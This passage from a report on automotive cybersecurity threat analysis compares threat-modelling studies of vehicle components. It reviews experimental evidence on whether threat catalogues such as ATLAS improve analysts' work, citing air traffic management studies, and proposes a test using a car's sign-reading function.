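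| Benyahya and colleagues | Automated-driving computer, Level 4 | STRIDE and LINDDUN | No HARA, by choice | 40 threat scenarios | Index doesn't measure disagreement |
| Rahim and colleagues | Whole autonomous vehicle | Research and reported incidents | Attacks and failures in one matrix | Camera attacks need immediate action | Priorities follow impact alone |
| Marques and colleagues | Headlamps | CAPEC and STRIDE | Severity from CAPEC, no HARA | Risk values of 3 and 2 | Two attacks, no learned function |

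Nobody has applied all five methods to the same car, so the table can't show which one finds the most. The studies also don't test whether the perception attacks they rate would change how a vehicle drives.

### Do catalogues help analysts?

None of these studies compares analysts who have a catalogue with analysts who don't. The best evidence comes from air traffic management. Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023), in *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis*, asked 15 professionals, some with a catalogue and some without, to find threats to a remotely operated airport control tower and suggest defences. Independent experts scored the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

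Among the professionals with security knowledge, the four who had a catalogue scored an average of 4.12 for their threats, compared with 2.80 for the five who did not. On this scale, 4 means the threats were specific to the scenario and 2 means they weren't. The scores for defences were 3.75 with a catalogue and 2.80 without. Both differences were statistically significant, but with only nine people, one unusually good or bad analyst could have changed the averages considerably.

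It is less clear whether a catalogue can replace security expertise. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reported that people without security expertise who used catalogues did as well as security experts who didn't use them. The 2023 paper, which shares three authors with the earlier one, calls this comparison inconclusive. Its tests showed neither a difference nor equivalence between the groups. A carmaker therefore shouldn't expect ATLAS to replace a security specialist.

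The researchers also tested two catalogues on 18 students, who worked in pairs. The aviation catalogue had 32 threats on 155 pages, and the general one had 621 on about 2,500 pages. The quality of the results didn't differ clearly, but the students found the aviation catalogue more useful. In the 2015 study, non-experts worried about finding their way around a large catalogue, while experts valued a common vocabulary and a check that they hadn't forgotten anything. These findings suggest that a short selection of ATLAS entries for vehicles might be easier to use than the full list, though nobody has tested this.

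Even the air traffic experiment doesn't show whether a catalogue helps people find more real threats. Labunets and colleagues chose not to count threats, because participants could copy any number of irrelevant ones from a catalogue. Experts scored how well the results suited the scenario, and nobody tried out the attacks. The experiment also didn't measure whether analysts with the same catalogue chose the same threats or gave them the same ratings.

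A carmaker could test both points with the example car. Several teams would get the same description of the sign-reading function and its data process, but only half of the teams would also get the ATLAS and ENISA lists. Testers would then try the proposed attacks on a closed track and on a copy of the training data. The carmaker could count how many of each team's attacks worked and compare how much the teams' feasibility ratings differed for the same attack path.
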